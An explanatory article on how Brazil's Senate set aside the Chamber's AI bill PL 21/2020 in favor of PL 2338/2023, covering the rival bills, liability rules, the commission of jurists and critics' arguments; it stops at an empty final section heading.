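# How Brazil's Senate shelved the AI bill PL 21/2020 in favor of PL 2338/2023

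## What PL 21/2020 said and how it reached the Senate

On 10 December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved PL 2338/2023, a new bill on artificial intelligence, and archived PL 21/2020, a shorter bill that the Chamber of Deputies had passed three years earlier. Senators never voted separately on the merits of the Chamber's text.

PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill in Brazil's Congress. Under article 65 of the Constitution, a bill must pass both houses of Congress, the Chamber of Deputies (the Chamber) and the Senate. The house that passes it first is the initiating house, and the other is the reviewing house. If the reviewing house approves the text unchanged, the bill goes to the President to sign or veto. If it rejects the text, the bill fails. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the initiating house, which makes the final decision on the amendments. PL 21/2020 came from a deputy, so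 the Chamber was the initiating house and the Senate the reviewing house.

In each house, a rapporteur (*relator*) writes the report on a bill and proposes the text that members vote on. That text may be a substitute (*substitutivo*), an amendment that replaces the whole bill. When several bills deal with the same subject, the Senate President can order joint processing (*tramitação conjunta*), so that they share one file, one report and one decision. If the Senate then approves one of the bills, the others become moot (*prejudicadas*), and the Senate archives them without a vote on their merits.

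The Senate president can declare a proposal moot in one sentence, as Rodrigo Pacheco did in an ordinary vote on airline refunds during the pandemic, transcribed in the Senado Federal's *55ª Sessão Deliberativa Remota* (2021). He announced that senators had approved the amended text and immediately declared the government's original measure and all remaining amendments moot.

### The Chamber's text

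Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, of the PDT party in the state of Ceará, proposed PL 21/2020 on 4 February 2020 (Data Privacy Brasil, *Nota Técnica*, 2021). Data Privacy Brasil is a data protection research association whose founder, Bruno Bioni, spoke at a public hearing on the bill. By July 2021 the bill was under an urgency procedure, which shortens the committee stage so that the full house can vote sooner.

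The Chamber passed the bill on 29 September 2021, by 413 votes to 15 according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021). The text was a substitute by the rapporteur, Deputy Luísa Canziani, who told the house that she had drawn on the best international experience in regulating AI. Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* put a cooking-gas subsidy approved the same day in its headline, rather than the AI bill.

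The final text, in a copy from the Câmara dos Deputados (2023), has ten articles. Article 1 sets the scope, and Article 2 defines an AI system as a computational process that works from objectives set by humans and can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its environment, producing predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The definition covers machine learning, systems based on logic or stored knowledge, and statistical methods. It excludes automation that only follows preset parameters and cannot learn.

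Articles 3 to 5 list aims, foundations and principles. The fifteen foundations in article 4 include free enterprise, human rights, national defense and data protection, along with encouragement of self-regulation through codes of conduct. Compliance with such a code could count as an indication of compliance with the law. Article 5 has eight principles, some firmer than others. The one on neutrality is only a recommendation that developers and operators look for unlawful biases and reduce them. The one on transparency gives people a right to clear information in three situations:

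- when they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot;
- when they want to know who is responsible for operating a system;
- when a system could pose a relevant risk to fundamental rights, in which case they may learn the general criteria by which it works.

Trade secrets limit this right, as does any law that provides otherwise. Another principle would allow the use of copyrighted works to train AI systems as long as the training did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work.

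Articles 6 and 8 set out how AI would be regulated. Article 6 gives guidelines for public authorities. They may write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law, and must first hold a public consultation and analyze the likely impact. The bill also calls for risk-based regulation, meaning stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. Officials would have to weigh that harm against the system's benefits and against the risks of similar systems that don't use AI. In high-risk cases they could ask for information about safety measures, but the bill does not define high risk. Article 6 also makes fault the default test for liability, with an exception for consumers.

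Under Article 8, bodies with technical competence in each sector would apply the guidelines, following regulations from the federal executive. They would monitor how operators manage risk, establish "rights, duties and responsibilities", and recognize self-regulatory institutions. The bill doesn't name these bodies, but the obvious candidates were existing regulators, such as the central bank for credit models and the health agency Anvisa for diagnostic software.

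Article 7 covers public promotion of AI, including investment in research, training for workers and teachers, and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). Article 9 reserves lawmaking on AI to the federal level to keep rules uniform across the country. This had some practical importance, since the state of Ceará passed its own law in 2021 requiring human supervision of AI systems. Article 10 would have brought the law into force 90 days after publication.

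PL 21/2020 was a principles-based bill that set out aims and guidelines but few enforceable duties. It set no fines, prohibited no type of system and created no new authority. The sector bodies would have had to write most of the binding rules later, and article 6 restricted how readily they could do so.

### The two Senate bills

The Senate already had AI bills of its own. On 16 September 2019, Senator Styvenson Valentim filed PL 5051/2019, on principles for the use of AI, and PL 5691/2019, on a national AI policy. The Senate joined PL 5051/2019 to PL 21/2020 in 2022. *Panorama da regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (Parentoni, Valentini and Alves, 2020), a survey of Brazilian AI regulation, focuses on PL 5051/2019.

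PL 5051/2019 has seven articles, and the fourth is the distinctive one. It provides that AI systems that make decisions "will always be auxiliary to human decision-making" (Valentim, 2019, *Bill of Law No. 5051 of 2019*). The kind of supervision would depend on the type, seriousness and implications of the decision, and the supervisor would be liable for any damage. In the bill's justification, Valentim wrote that the aim was not to stop technological progress but to reconcile it with the value of human work. The liability rule is simple, but it puts the whole burden on the supervisor, even when the developer is at fault.

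On 12 March 2021, Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo filed PL 872/2021 to bring international ethical guidelines from the Montreal Declaration and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, into Brazilian law (Vital do Rêgo, 2021, *Bill of Law No. 872 of 2021*). The bill's justification is mainly economic, citing a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth by 2035 and raise productivity by up to 40%. It would require AI systems to respect people's autonomy, be open to democratic scrutiny, allow human intervention and produce traceable decisions free of discriminatory bias, but it sets no penalty for systems that don't.

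| | PL 21/2020 | PL 5051/2019 | PL 872/2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Deputy Eduardo Bismarck | Senator Styvenson Valentim | Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo |
| Articles | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Definition of AI | Yes | No | No |
| Human control | No general requirement | AI always auxiliary to human decisions | Human intervention whenever necessary |
| Liability for damage | Fault-based by default, strict toward consumers | The system's supervisor | No rule |
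| Who applies the law | Sector bodies | No body named | No body named |
| Entry into force | 90 days after publication | 45 days after publication | On publication |

All three bills are principles-based, and much of their language overlaps. They conflict mainly over human control and liability. Valentim's rule on supervisors and the Chamber's fault-based default could not both be adopted without some rewriting.

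### How far PL 872/2021 had advanced

PL 872/2021 came close to a vote in the Senate four months before the Chamber passed PL 21/2020. Under the Senate's remote-voting rules, the bill went to the full Senate without a committee stage. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021) records that on 25 May 2021 the bill went onto the next day's agenda, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur.

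By the deadline on the afternoon of 26 May, senators had submitted 17 amendments, which *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024) later summarized. Paulo Paim wanted a study of the effect on jobs before AI entered public or consumer services. Weverton and Eduardo Braga each proposed a ban on using AI to spread false news. Weverton also wanted to add a definition of AI, which the bill lacked, and he and Rose de Freitas sought to delete a guarantee that adoption would be gradual. Rogério Carvalho asked for decisions that people could trace and explain. Valentim's amendment would have inserted the central rule of his own bill, that AI must always be auxiliary and its supervisor liable.

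When the sitting opened that afternoon, Gomes asked to withdraw the bill from the agenda. He said he had received information the day before about similar bills and wanted time to hear from outside organizations and write the best possible report with Vital do Rêgo. Pacheco agreed. Senator Izalci Lucas said he had already drafted a request for a debate on the subject. The next day, the Senate approved a request by Gomes and others, whose signatories ranged from senators of the left-wing PT to Flávio Bolsonaro.

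Senator Eduardo Girão opened the debate on 16 July 2021 by explaining that the amendments had considerably widened the original proposal, according to the Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021). He also said that the European Union had begun discussing a regulatory framework in April and that PL 21/2020 was moving through the Chamber under an urgency procedure. Senators therefore knew that a rival text might reach them.

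Most of the twelve guests on the list came from government bodies and technology business associations. Luis Felipe Salin Monteiro, who ran digital government at the Ministry of the Economy, praised the bill's ethical principles but wanted more public discussion because he thought legal limits might hold back development. Henrique de Oliveira Miguel of the science ministry was more favorable to legislation and thought Brazil needed rules that went beyond its data protection law. Senator Esperidião Amin asked for a clause requiring periodic review of whatever the Senate adopted.

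The debate did not restart PL 872/2021's progress toward a vote. Senator Rodrigo Cunha took the next step on 13 October 2021, two weeks after the Chamber had passed PL 21/2020, when he asked for the Senate's science and technology committee to examine PL 872/2021. This would have added the committee stage that the bill had skipped in May.

### The arrival of PL 21/2020

The text that the Chamber sent to the Senate is dated 30 September 2021, the day after the vote. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020) lists no further step until 22 November, when Cunha asked that the science committee hear the bill, as he had done for PL 872/2021. Three days later a congressional caucus on entrepreneurship wrote to the Senate in favor of passing it.

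The Senate formally began considering PL 21/2020 on 3 February 2022, when it read and published the bill. The same day, the Senate President ordered that it be processed jointly with PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. The stated reason was that the three bills dealt with a related subject, which is the test in article 48 of the Senate's rules.

The order also cited Request 1,593/2021, which Valentim had submitted on 25 May 2021, the day before PL 872/2021 was due for a vote. The Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 1593, de 2021* (2021) shows that he asked only to join that bill with his own PL 5051/2019. It did not mention PL 21/2020, which was still in the Chamber. The timing suggests that Valentim wanted to keep the Senate from deciding on the newer bill while his own waited, and his amendment to PL 872/2021 fits that reading. More than eight months later, the Senate President granted the request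 and added PL 21/2020 to the group.

The order put three bills at very different stages into one file. PL 21/2020 had the support of a large majority of the Chamber but no rapporteur in the Senate. PL 872/2021 had a rapporteur and 17 amendments. PL 5051/2019 had been waiting since 2019, with a request for a public hearing still pending. After that, the Senate could not easily take up the Chamber's text without also deciding what to do with the two senators' bills.

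The Senate could still have approved PL 21/2020 quickly and declared the other two bills moot. But the order sent all three back to the Senate's general secretariat without assigning them to a committee. On 4 March 2022, Cunha's request for a science committee hearing was not yet on the agenda. By then the Senate President had created a commission of jurists to help draft a substitute for the three bills, in an act that Senado Federal (2022) dates to 17 February.

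## The case for passing the Chamber's text and the case for rewriting it

The dispute over PL 21/2020 in late 2021 and early 2022 was more about how much an AI law should contain than about whether Brazil should have one. Supporters wanted the Senate to pass the Chamber's short text and leave the details to later rules. Critics wanted at least the most important duties in the law itself.

### The case for passage

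The Parliamentary Front for Entrepreneurship, a caucus with members from both houses, made the most direct request for passage. In a letter of 25 November 2021, it supported the bill's approval and asked the Senate's governing board to start moving it through the Senate. The Senate's one-sentence summary of the letter gives no reasons.

The Chamber's bill favored self-regulation over new AI rules. This approach makes sense if AI is a young technology whose harms are hard to list in advance, and if existing consumer and data protection laws already cover many of them. A short federal law could set common principles and keep states from adopting conflicting rules, while regulators dealt with specific problems as they appeared. Detailed duties written in 2021 might also have become outdated quickly, since ChatGPT came out 14 months after the Chamber's vote.

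Some of the best arguments for caution came from the jurists whom the Senate appointed to work on a replacement. The Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) transcribes their first meeting, on 30 March 2022. Their chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, warned that it was risky to answer questions nobody had yet asked. Danilo Doneda pointed out that AI concepts were much less settled in 2022 than the concepts behind Brazil's internet and data protection laws had been when Congress passed those laws. Miriam Wimmer, who worked at the national data protection authority, expected that any law would need to be supplemented by codes of conduct and other forms of self-regulation. These remarks fit the idea of a modest first law, though they did not amount to support for passing PL 21/2020 unchanged.

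Economic growth was another argument. Thiago Sombra, also a member of the commission, cited research from the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institution, which estimated that AI could add up to 7% to Brazil's GDP by around 2030. His colleague Juliano Maranhão wanted the law to encourage investment and reduce bureaucracy. The estimate doesn't show that Brazil would gain more under the Chamber's text than under a stricter one.

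Both sides could appeal to legal certainty. If PL 21/2020 had passed, companies would soon have known that Brazil preferred light rules and could have invested accordingly. But Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, told the same meeting that adequate regulation was essential for the legal certainty that investment and innovation need. Under the Chamber's bill, companies would still have had to wait for the sector bodies to write most of the binding rules.

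### Whether principles were enough

Data Privacy Brasil argued in 2021 that PL 21/2020 had too many principles and too little binding force. Governments had at first relied on ethical guidelines and voluntary standards for AI, but some were moving toward enforceable rules. In the association's view, the bill would be a law but contain little that could be enforced. The association also thought the bill gave too much weight to economic goals.

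Some machine-learning systems work in ways even experts cannot fully explain, and the association accepted that principles could guide developers until regulators knew enough to set more specific duties. It thought purely prohibitive regulation had a poor record and recommended combining principles with binding rules.

Data Privacy Brasil's most concrete proposal concerned the AI impact report, in which a developer or operator describes a system's risks and the measures taken against them. The original bill already defined this report and allowed public authorities to ask for its publication. Data Privacy Brasil wanted the law to set out the report's minimum contents, because the data protection law had created a similar report without a clear procedure and left companies unsure what to do. It also wanted the people whom a system might affect to take part in the assessment. It described Canada's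 assessment tool for government departments as a model. The tool asks, for example, whether a system will replace a human decision and whether its process will be hard to explain. Departments complete it at the design stage and again before the system goes into use.

The Chamber instead dropped the impact report from its final text. This strengthens the critics' case, because the change made the bill less demanding on this point.

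IRIS, a nonprofit research institute that studies the internet and society, commented on that final text in a submission to the commission of jurists. Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues objected in *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* that the provisions on discrimination were among the weakest and stated no consequences for developers and operators who ignored them. The institute wanted an explicit commitment against racism, and cited a news report that a facial recognition system in Ceará had included a photo of the American actor Michael B. Jordan as that of a suspect in a massacre.

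IRIS also argued that the bill was a step backward from Brazil's data protection law. Article 20 of that law lets people ask for a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests, and for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind them. PL 21/2020 included a narrower right to information and no right to a review. The criticism is slightly overstated, since the bill would not have repealed article 20, but the bill also would not have closed an existing gap in the law. Public bodies often use automated tools to support decisions that an official formally makes, and a strict reading of "fully automated" excludes these decisions. IRIS wanted a right to human review that would cover them too.

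Critics compared the Chamber's bill with the European Commission's proposal of April 2021. Unlike the Chamber's bill, the European proposal banned some practices outright, including hidden manipulation of people's behavior and general social scoring, in which authorities rate people on their conduct. Silva and colleagues also contrasted the Brazilian bill's single definition with the 44 in the European text. The purpose of the definitions matters more than their number. The European proposal used them to assign different duties to suppliers, importers and users, while the Chamber's bill contained few duties.

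Legal scholars and ethicists had similar complaints. *Relatório sobre Inteligência Artificial e o Projeto de Lei 21/20* (2022), from CEST, a research center on technology and society at the University of São Paulo, came out of an international online meeting on 25 September 2021, four days before the Chamber's vote. In a chapter titled "good intention, bad execution", the philosopher Emmanuel Goffi criticized the bill's "fuzzy wording" and its "copy-paste syndrome" with regard to European principles. The report closes with proposals for rewording the bill article by article, so its organizers evidently thought the text was worth repairing.

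### Who would enforce the law

The bill gave sector bodies a monitoring role, so IRIS went too far when it claimed that the bill provided no oversight mechanisms. But the bill didn't say what these bodies could do to an operator who ignored them. Silva and colleagues accepted that codes of conduct could be useful alongside binding controls, but argued that codes alone could weaken compliance, because a company that broke them would face no serious consequences.

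A good argument for using existing regulators is that the central bank, for example, already understands lending, which a new AI authority would have to learn. The arrangement works less well for systems that no sector regulator clearly covers, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Some of the jurists raised enforcement at their first meeting. Fabrício da Mota Alves wanted the commission to consider a role for the state in inspecting AI systems and giving companies reasons to comply. He said good legal drafting would not be enough without effective ways to hold people responsible. In the same speech, he praised Bismarck for starting the debate and told him he would find supporters on the commission.

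Data Privacy Brasil was especially concerned about the government's use of AI. People often cannot avoid dealing with the state when they need schooling, health care or benefits, so the association asked for a separate chapter on public bodies. It wanted public bodies to consult the people an AI system would affect before buying it, and it argued that trade secrets should not prevent audits of systems already in use.

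### Whether the Chamber had heard enough people

In *Senado Federal instala comissão de juristas para elaborar o projeto de regulação*, a note for the law firm BMA, Palhares (2022) reported that some civil society groups and jurists had criticized the Chamber for passing the bill quickly and without hearings or consultations for interested parties.

Part of this complaint is wrong. The Chamber's science and technology committee had held the hearing at which Bruno Bioni spoke, and Data Privacy Brasil followed up with a table of suggested wording. Cueva also said that the Chamber had held several hearings and that the commission would try to use them.

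The complaint about speed is more convincing. The association's note cites a report published in August 2021 but still comments on the original bill, so the association probably wrote it only weeks before the vote on 29 September. The urgency procedure left little time to study the substitute that deputies passed. The large majority in favor shows broad political support, but not how carefully the Chamber had examined the text.

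Business groups later made much the same complaint about the Senate. In February 2023, the software industry association ABES and another organization asked senators not to vote on the commission's report until after a broad public consultation, according to the Senado Federal.

### Liability and the case of a refused loan

The two sides disagreed most concretely about who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Article 6 of the Chamber's text set a guideline that future rules should follow fault-based liability, under which a victim must show negligence or intent, unless another law provided otherwise. The rules were also to consider whether a company had made "reasonable efforts" in line with "best market practices". For harm to consumers, the bill kept strict liability, under which a victim needs to show only the harm and its cause.

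Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a personal loan. The bank's automated system confuses her with someone who has unpaid debts and rejects her application. She borrows elsewhere at a higher interest rate, which costs her an extra 3,000 reais.

Under fault-based liability, she would first have to prove that the system made an error and that the error caused her loss. She would then have to show that the bank had been careless, for example by ignoring earlier complaints or never testing the system. The bank could reply that it had bought the software from a reputable supplier and tested it as other banks do. If the court found these efforts reasonable, she would bear the loss of 3,000 reais herself, even though she had done nothing wrong.

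Under strict liability, the bank would have to compensate her once she proved that the error had caused her loss, however carefully it had tested the system. The bank could then try to recover the money from the software supplier. She would still lose her case if the system had used correct data and the bank had refused her for a lawful reason.

In both cases she would need to find out how the system reached its decision, so the dispute over transparency also affects liability. She would struggle to use a right to compensation if the only evidence of an error were inside the bank's software.

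The loan applicant would probably count as a consumer, so the Chamber's bill would have applied strict liability to her claim. The result could be different if the same mistake had led an employer's screening software to reject her for a job. She would not be the employer's customer, so the fault-based default would apply unless another law protected her. Mendes mentioned this kind of harm at the commission's first meeting, citing hiring systems that discriminate because their developers used biased historical data.

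The best argument for the Chamber's default is that it would spare developers who had taken proper care from paying for errors they could not have prevented. This matters most to small companies, which may be unable to absorb or insure against such claims. Silva and colleagues thought companies should bear the burden because it would otherwise fall on the people harmed, who in Brazil were likely to be already vulnerable.

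They called the bill's liability provisions "inconsistent and harmful". The bill referred to the consumer code and the data protection law without making clear which rule applied in which case. They preferred strict liability for companies and institutions, depending on their role in supplying the product or service, and wanted proof of fault to be required only in claims against individuals, such as programmers and employees. Separate rules are more workable than a single one, although courts would still have to decide how much each company in the supply chain had contributed to the harm.

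### Pacheco's decision

Rodrigo Pacheco created the commission of jurists through Act 4/2022 of 17 February 2022, two weeks after the Senate joined the three bills. According to the Senate's official summary and the commission's internal rules (*Regulamento da Comissão de Juristas*), the commission's task was to help draft a substitute to inform the Senate's consideration of all three.

Pacheco explained his reasons in a message for the commission's first meeting. He wrote that AI increasingly influenced public and private life, mostly for the better but not always, and that the time had come to regulate it. He wanted Congress to examine how new technologies affect democracy, how to determine legal responsibility for events that AI causes, and how to combat the discriminatory and racist potential of algorithms such as facial recognition. He said the jurists' knowledge of Brazilian and foreign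 law would help members of Congress make a "more technical and conscious" assessment of the bills.

Critics found the Chamber's text weak on two of the three subjects Pacheco asked about, responsibility and discrimination. But he did not criticize the text in the message, and he mentioned it only as one of the three bills under consideration.

Others gave reasons for the commission that do not appear in Pacheco's message. Palhares linked it to criticism of the Chamber's haste and to calls for a wider discussion during the Senate's debates on PL 872/2021. Bioni, by then a member of the commission, credited Pacheco and Gomes with understanding that the subject was complex and that a group of jurists could bring fresh ideas to it. Both explanations are plausible, and Palhares's fits the sequence of events well.

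The act left PL 21/2020 pending in the Senate. The jurists had no vote there, and senators could ignore their draft and approve the Chamber's text unchanged. But Pacheco made this less likely by asking for a substitute, which gave senators a reason to wait for the new text.

Cueva presented the commission's work as a continuation of the Chamber's. At the first meeting, which Bismarck attended, he said that the Chamber's bill had helped overcome early hesitation about whether to regulate AI, and that the commission's task was to help draft "the Senate's substitute". If senators had approved such a substitute as an amendment to PL 21/2020, deputies would have had the final say on it.

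## The commission of jurists and the draft that became PL 2338/2023

The commission of jurists first met on 30 March 2022 and delivered its draft on 6 December. Its members still described the text as a substitute for PL 21/2020 and the two senators' bills. Five months later, Pacheco used it as the basis for a new bill under his own name.

### The members

Pacheco had appointed 18 people from universities, legal practice and public service. Besides Cueva and Mendes, they included data protection specialists such as Bioni, Doneda and Wimmer, and Claudia Lima Marques, a leading scholar of consumer law. Another member, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, was a legislative consultant for the Senate. Because the members were all jurists, computer scientists could contribute only as witnesses or in writing.

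*Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (García and Venturini, 2024) reports that more than 50 civil society organizations wrote to the Senate President in February 2022 to object that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists. *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), by the nonprofit Ação Educativa, also reports complaints that the selection ignored regional balance and left out people affected by AI products.

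Ação Educativa thought the wider range of speakers at the public hearings had partly solved the problem, though speakers could not draft the text or vote on it. The commission's final report described the speakers as diverse in race and gender. García and Venturini could not check this because the Senate had published no data on the speakers' race or gender.

### Hearings and written submissions

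The commission held 12 panels with 61 speakers over four days in April and May 2022. An international seminar on 9 and 10 June had another 26 speakers. The commission also received 102 written submissions, according to Cueva's delivery speech (Senado Federal, *Discurso Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). García and Venturini counted 103. Their breakdown by sector counts a few participants twice because they belonged to more than one sector.

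| Sector | Hearings | Written submissions | International seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 | 13 | 11 |
| Private sector | 19 | 37 | 5 |
| Civil society | 13 | 19 | 6 |
| Government | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Individuals | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Academics were the largest group at the hearings, and business sent the most written submissions. Of its 37 submissions, 32 came from associations and five from individual companies.

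Some speakers wanted a law with a European structure and Brazilian content. The Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for 28 April record that Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a technology research institute, recommended a scale from uses the law should prohibit to uses it should encourage. He thought Brazil would have to decide for itself what belonged at each level. For example, he said that police use of facial recognition raises different questions in a country with structural racism, and that agriculture might deserve active encouragement. On the same panel, the computer scientist Virgílio Almeida compared AI rules to the approval of new medicines and said companies should not simply regulate themselves. But he was uneasy about how fast Brazil was moving, since the other governments he listed were still discussing their rules.

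On 12 May, Jamila Venturini of the digital rights organization Derechos Digitales said that principles were a useful starting point but could not protect people by themselves (Senado Federal, *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). One of her examples was Brazil's pandemic emergency aid. An algorithm decided who would receive it, with no human review or administrative appeal, and the resulting disputes overloaded the courts. She wanted public bodies to study the likely effects on human rights before adopting such systems.

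The law firm TozziniFreire Advogados (2022) defended the Chamber's approach in its written submission. It argued that specific duties would not suit every industry and could soon become outdated. It also proposed deleting two of the three situations in which PL 21/2020 gave people a right to information.

The commission originally had 120 days, which Cueva called a very short period at the first meeting, according to the Senado Federal. That period would have ended in late July. In May, Venturini asked for an extension because the subject was so complex, and on 14 July the commission gained another 120 days. Cueva gave no reason for the extension when he reported it in December, but the commission may have needed more time to work through the comments it had received. TozziniFreire's arrived on 10 June, the last day of the seminar, which would have left less than seven weeks to study the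 material and write a law.

On 18 May the members divided into five groups, which covered concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk, innovation, and supervision. They did most of their debating in private. The Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for the delivery meeting on 6 December record Marques saying that members had spoken little in the public meetings and done much more in the others. Ana Frazão had predicted at the first meeting that members would disagree about methods, but the public transcripts don't show who gave way on what.

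### The report and its view of the Chamber's bill

The commission unanimously approved its report on 1 December 2022, at a meeting that lasted 49 minutes (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). Doneda, who had led the group on concepts, was too ill to attend and died before the commission delivered the report on 6 December. On 8 December the Senate attached the report to the file of PL 21/2020. The report fills 913 pages of a supplement to the Senate's gazette, but the draft law has a little over 40 articles.

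Mendes, who summarized the report for the other members, called the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, valuable and pioneering. She credited it with adopting internationally recognized principles and identifying the role companies and other actors should play in applying them. She said the commission had tried to go further on these and other points. Mota Alves called the Chamber's bill "quite interesting" and thought the Senate's version might have more legitimacy because the commission had heard so many people.

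Neither of them criticized the Chamber's text, but the commission's draft was a very different kind of law.

| | PL 21/2020 | The commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of affected people | Clear information in three situations | Information, explanation, challenge, human participation, correction of bias, privacy |
| Risk classes | High risk mentioned but not defined | Prohibited uses and a list of high-risk uses |
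| Liability | Fault-based by default, strict toward consumers | Strict for high-risk systems, presumed fault for others, consumer law unchanged |
| Supervision | Existing sector bodies | An authority that the federal executive would designate |
| Sanctions | None | Penalties for breaking the law |

### Rights, risk and liability

The draft placed duties on suppliers, which develop AI systems to sell or to use in a service, and operators, which use the systems for their own purposes. The European proposal called operators "users", but the commission avoided the word because Brazilians would take it to mean consumers.

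Anyone affected by an AI system would have rights against both, whatever the system's level of risk. People could ask for an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction, and could challenge results that had legal effects or significantly affected their interests. The right to human participation was weaker because it depended on the context and the state of the technology.

Before putting a system on the market, the supplier would check which risk class it belonged to. The draft prohibited three uses as an "excessive risk":

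- subliminal techniques that lead people to harm their health or safety;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as age or disability, with the same result;
- general social scoring by public authorities.

The high-risk list included recruitment, credit assessment, access to education, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, criminal investigation and border control. Suppliers and operators of these systems would have to document them, keep automatic logs, test their reliability and manage data to reduce discriminatory bias. Public bodies would also have to consult the public before using high-risk systems. Members debated whether to write a separate chapter on the state, as Data Privacy Brasil had wanted, and settled for one article giving public bodies extra duties.

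Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, each according to its share in causing the damage. For other systems, the law would presume fault, so the company would have to prove it had not been negligent. Strict liability would have changed the outcome for the job applicant whom screening software rejects by mistake, because recruitment counted as high-risk and she would not have to show that anyone had been careless.

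Mendes argued that a central authority was needed to receive the impact reports on high-risk systems, update the high-risk list and check that companies were meeting their duties. The draft left the choice of authority to the executive, without deciding whether to expand the data protection authority or create a new body.

The draft left out the explicit principle against racism that Silva and colleagues had requested. Its twelve principles include non-discrimination, but none names racism, even though Mendes told the commission that structural racism had been one of its main concerns. Maranhão said the members had also left the effects of AI on employment and the environment for later policy debates.

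### What came from the European proposal

The draft most closely resembles the European Commission's April 2021 proposal in its risk classes. At the jurists' first meeting, Cueva had mentioned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of age or disability as European examples of serious risk, and the draft prohibited both. Its ban on social scoring also had a European counterpart, and the two high-risk lists overlap heavily.

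The rights and liability rules draw much less on the European proposal, which was mainly a product safety law. It gave affected people no general right to an explanation or to challenge decisions, and it left compensation to other laws. The Brazilian draft covered both rights and compensation, like Brazil's data protection law and consumer code.

The two texts also treated facial recognition differently. The European proposal banned most live biometric identification by police in public places. The Brazilian draft instead allowed police to use it only if Congress first passed a specific federal law. Civil society groups had asked for a complete ban, and Ação Educativa reports that they criticized the commission for not adopting one.

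Besides European influences, the commission drew on OECD recommendations, as the Chamber had done for PL 21/2020 (Palhares and Villela, 2023, *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*).

### Objections to the draft

On 13 February 2023, ABES and its partner group, which the Senate's file lists only as MCB, asked for a public consultation. ABES also sent a statement of the business sector's position that day and further comments on 23 March, according to the Senado Federal.

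The commission had consulted widely, and ABES itself had a speaker, Loren Spíndola, on the first panel. But business groups had no chance to comment on the actual articles, because all the hearings took place before the draft existed and the commission kept the text private until it delivered the report. What they wanted had a precedent in the preparation of Brazil's internet law, when the government put the draft online for 45 days and let people comment on each article. Thiago Sombra accepted at the delivery meeting that the commission's text would need another round of debate and changes in Congress.

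After Pacheco had turned the draft into a bill, Pedro Ramos, a law professor and technology lawyer, argued that the commission had overcorrected for the vagueness of the earlier bills and written too detailed a law (RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*). Large technology companies can afford to comply with heavy rules more easily than their smaller rivals, so the law might make the market more concentrated. The draft partly addresses this concern by reserving most duties for high-risk systems, but a small company that sells recruitment software would still have to meet them.

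Ramos also thought the bill was extremely similar to the European one, and that Brazil risked becoming a test case for rules whose effects nobody had yet seen. The European law was still under negotiation when he wrote. A speaker who introduced the bill at a later meeting, transcribed by the Senado Federal, also said that it reproduced European guidelines on many points. The criticism is fair for the risk classes, where the commission adapted the European model less than Steibel had advised, but weaker for the chapters on rights and liability.

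He made several other objections:

- **Outdated lists.** Ramos expected technology to overtake a list of high-risk uses written into law. The authority could update the list, so this problem looks manageable.
- **A powerful regulator.** He feared that companies could capture a central authority and that prosecutors and courts would lose influence. The draft did let people enforce their rights in court as well as before the authority.
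- **Missing industries.** He said the sectors that use AI had taken little part in the commission's debates. Banks, manufacturers and a hospital did have speakers at the hearings, but no agricultural organization did, despite the sector's importance to Brazil's economy.

An undated open letter on the website of the digital business association camara-e.net, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*, also asked members of Congress to consider options closer to Brazil's own legal experience.

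These critics did not necessarily want the Senate to pass PL 21/2020 instead. Ramos praised its definitions but thought it was too broad and contained too little about bias. He considered Pacheco's bill the most complete of the four then before the Senate.

### From substitute to new bill

Pacheco filed PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. It had 45 articles and would have taken effect one year after publication. The maximum fine was 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation. In a report published by the legal news site Migalhas, Gomes later wrote that the bill had reused much of the commission's draft.

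In his justification for the bill, Pacheco traced it to the commission's conclusions. He presented the bill as a way to protect people already affected by AI systems while giving companies predictable rules. Bioni had likewise argued, when the commission delivered its report, that protection and innovation could go together.

In the bill's justification, Pacheco does not explain why he filed a new bill when he had asked for a substitute. Ramos found no reason in the commission's report either, and suggested rivalry over legislation or growing hostility to big technology companies as possible motives. The commission would have had no reason to explain a new bill, because it had delivered the draft substitute that Pacheco requested. As late as 16 February 2023, the Senate's file recorded only that the three older bills were still moving together and awaiting further orders.

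Legislative procedure suggests a more specific motive for starting a new bill. If the Senate had passed a substitute for PL 21/2020, the deputies could have rejected the changes and sent their own 2021 text to the President. A new bill made the Senate the initiating house, which gave senators the last word on any changes by the Chamber. The risk was that the Chamber could reject the new bill outright and leave Brazil with no AI law.

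PL 21/2020 remained pending when Pacheco filed his bill. The Senate did not put the two into the same file until August 2023.

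## How PL 2338/2023 displaced PL 21/2020, and what followed

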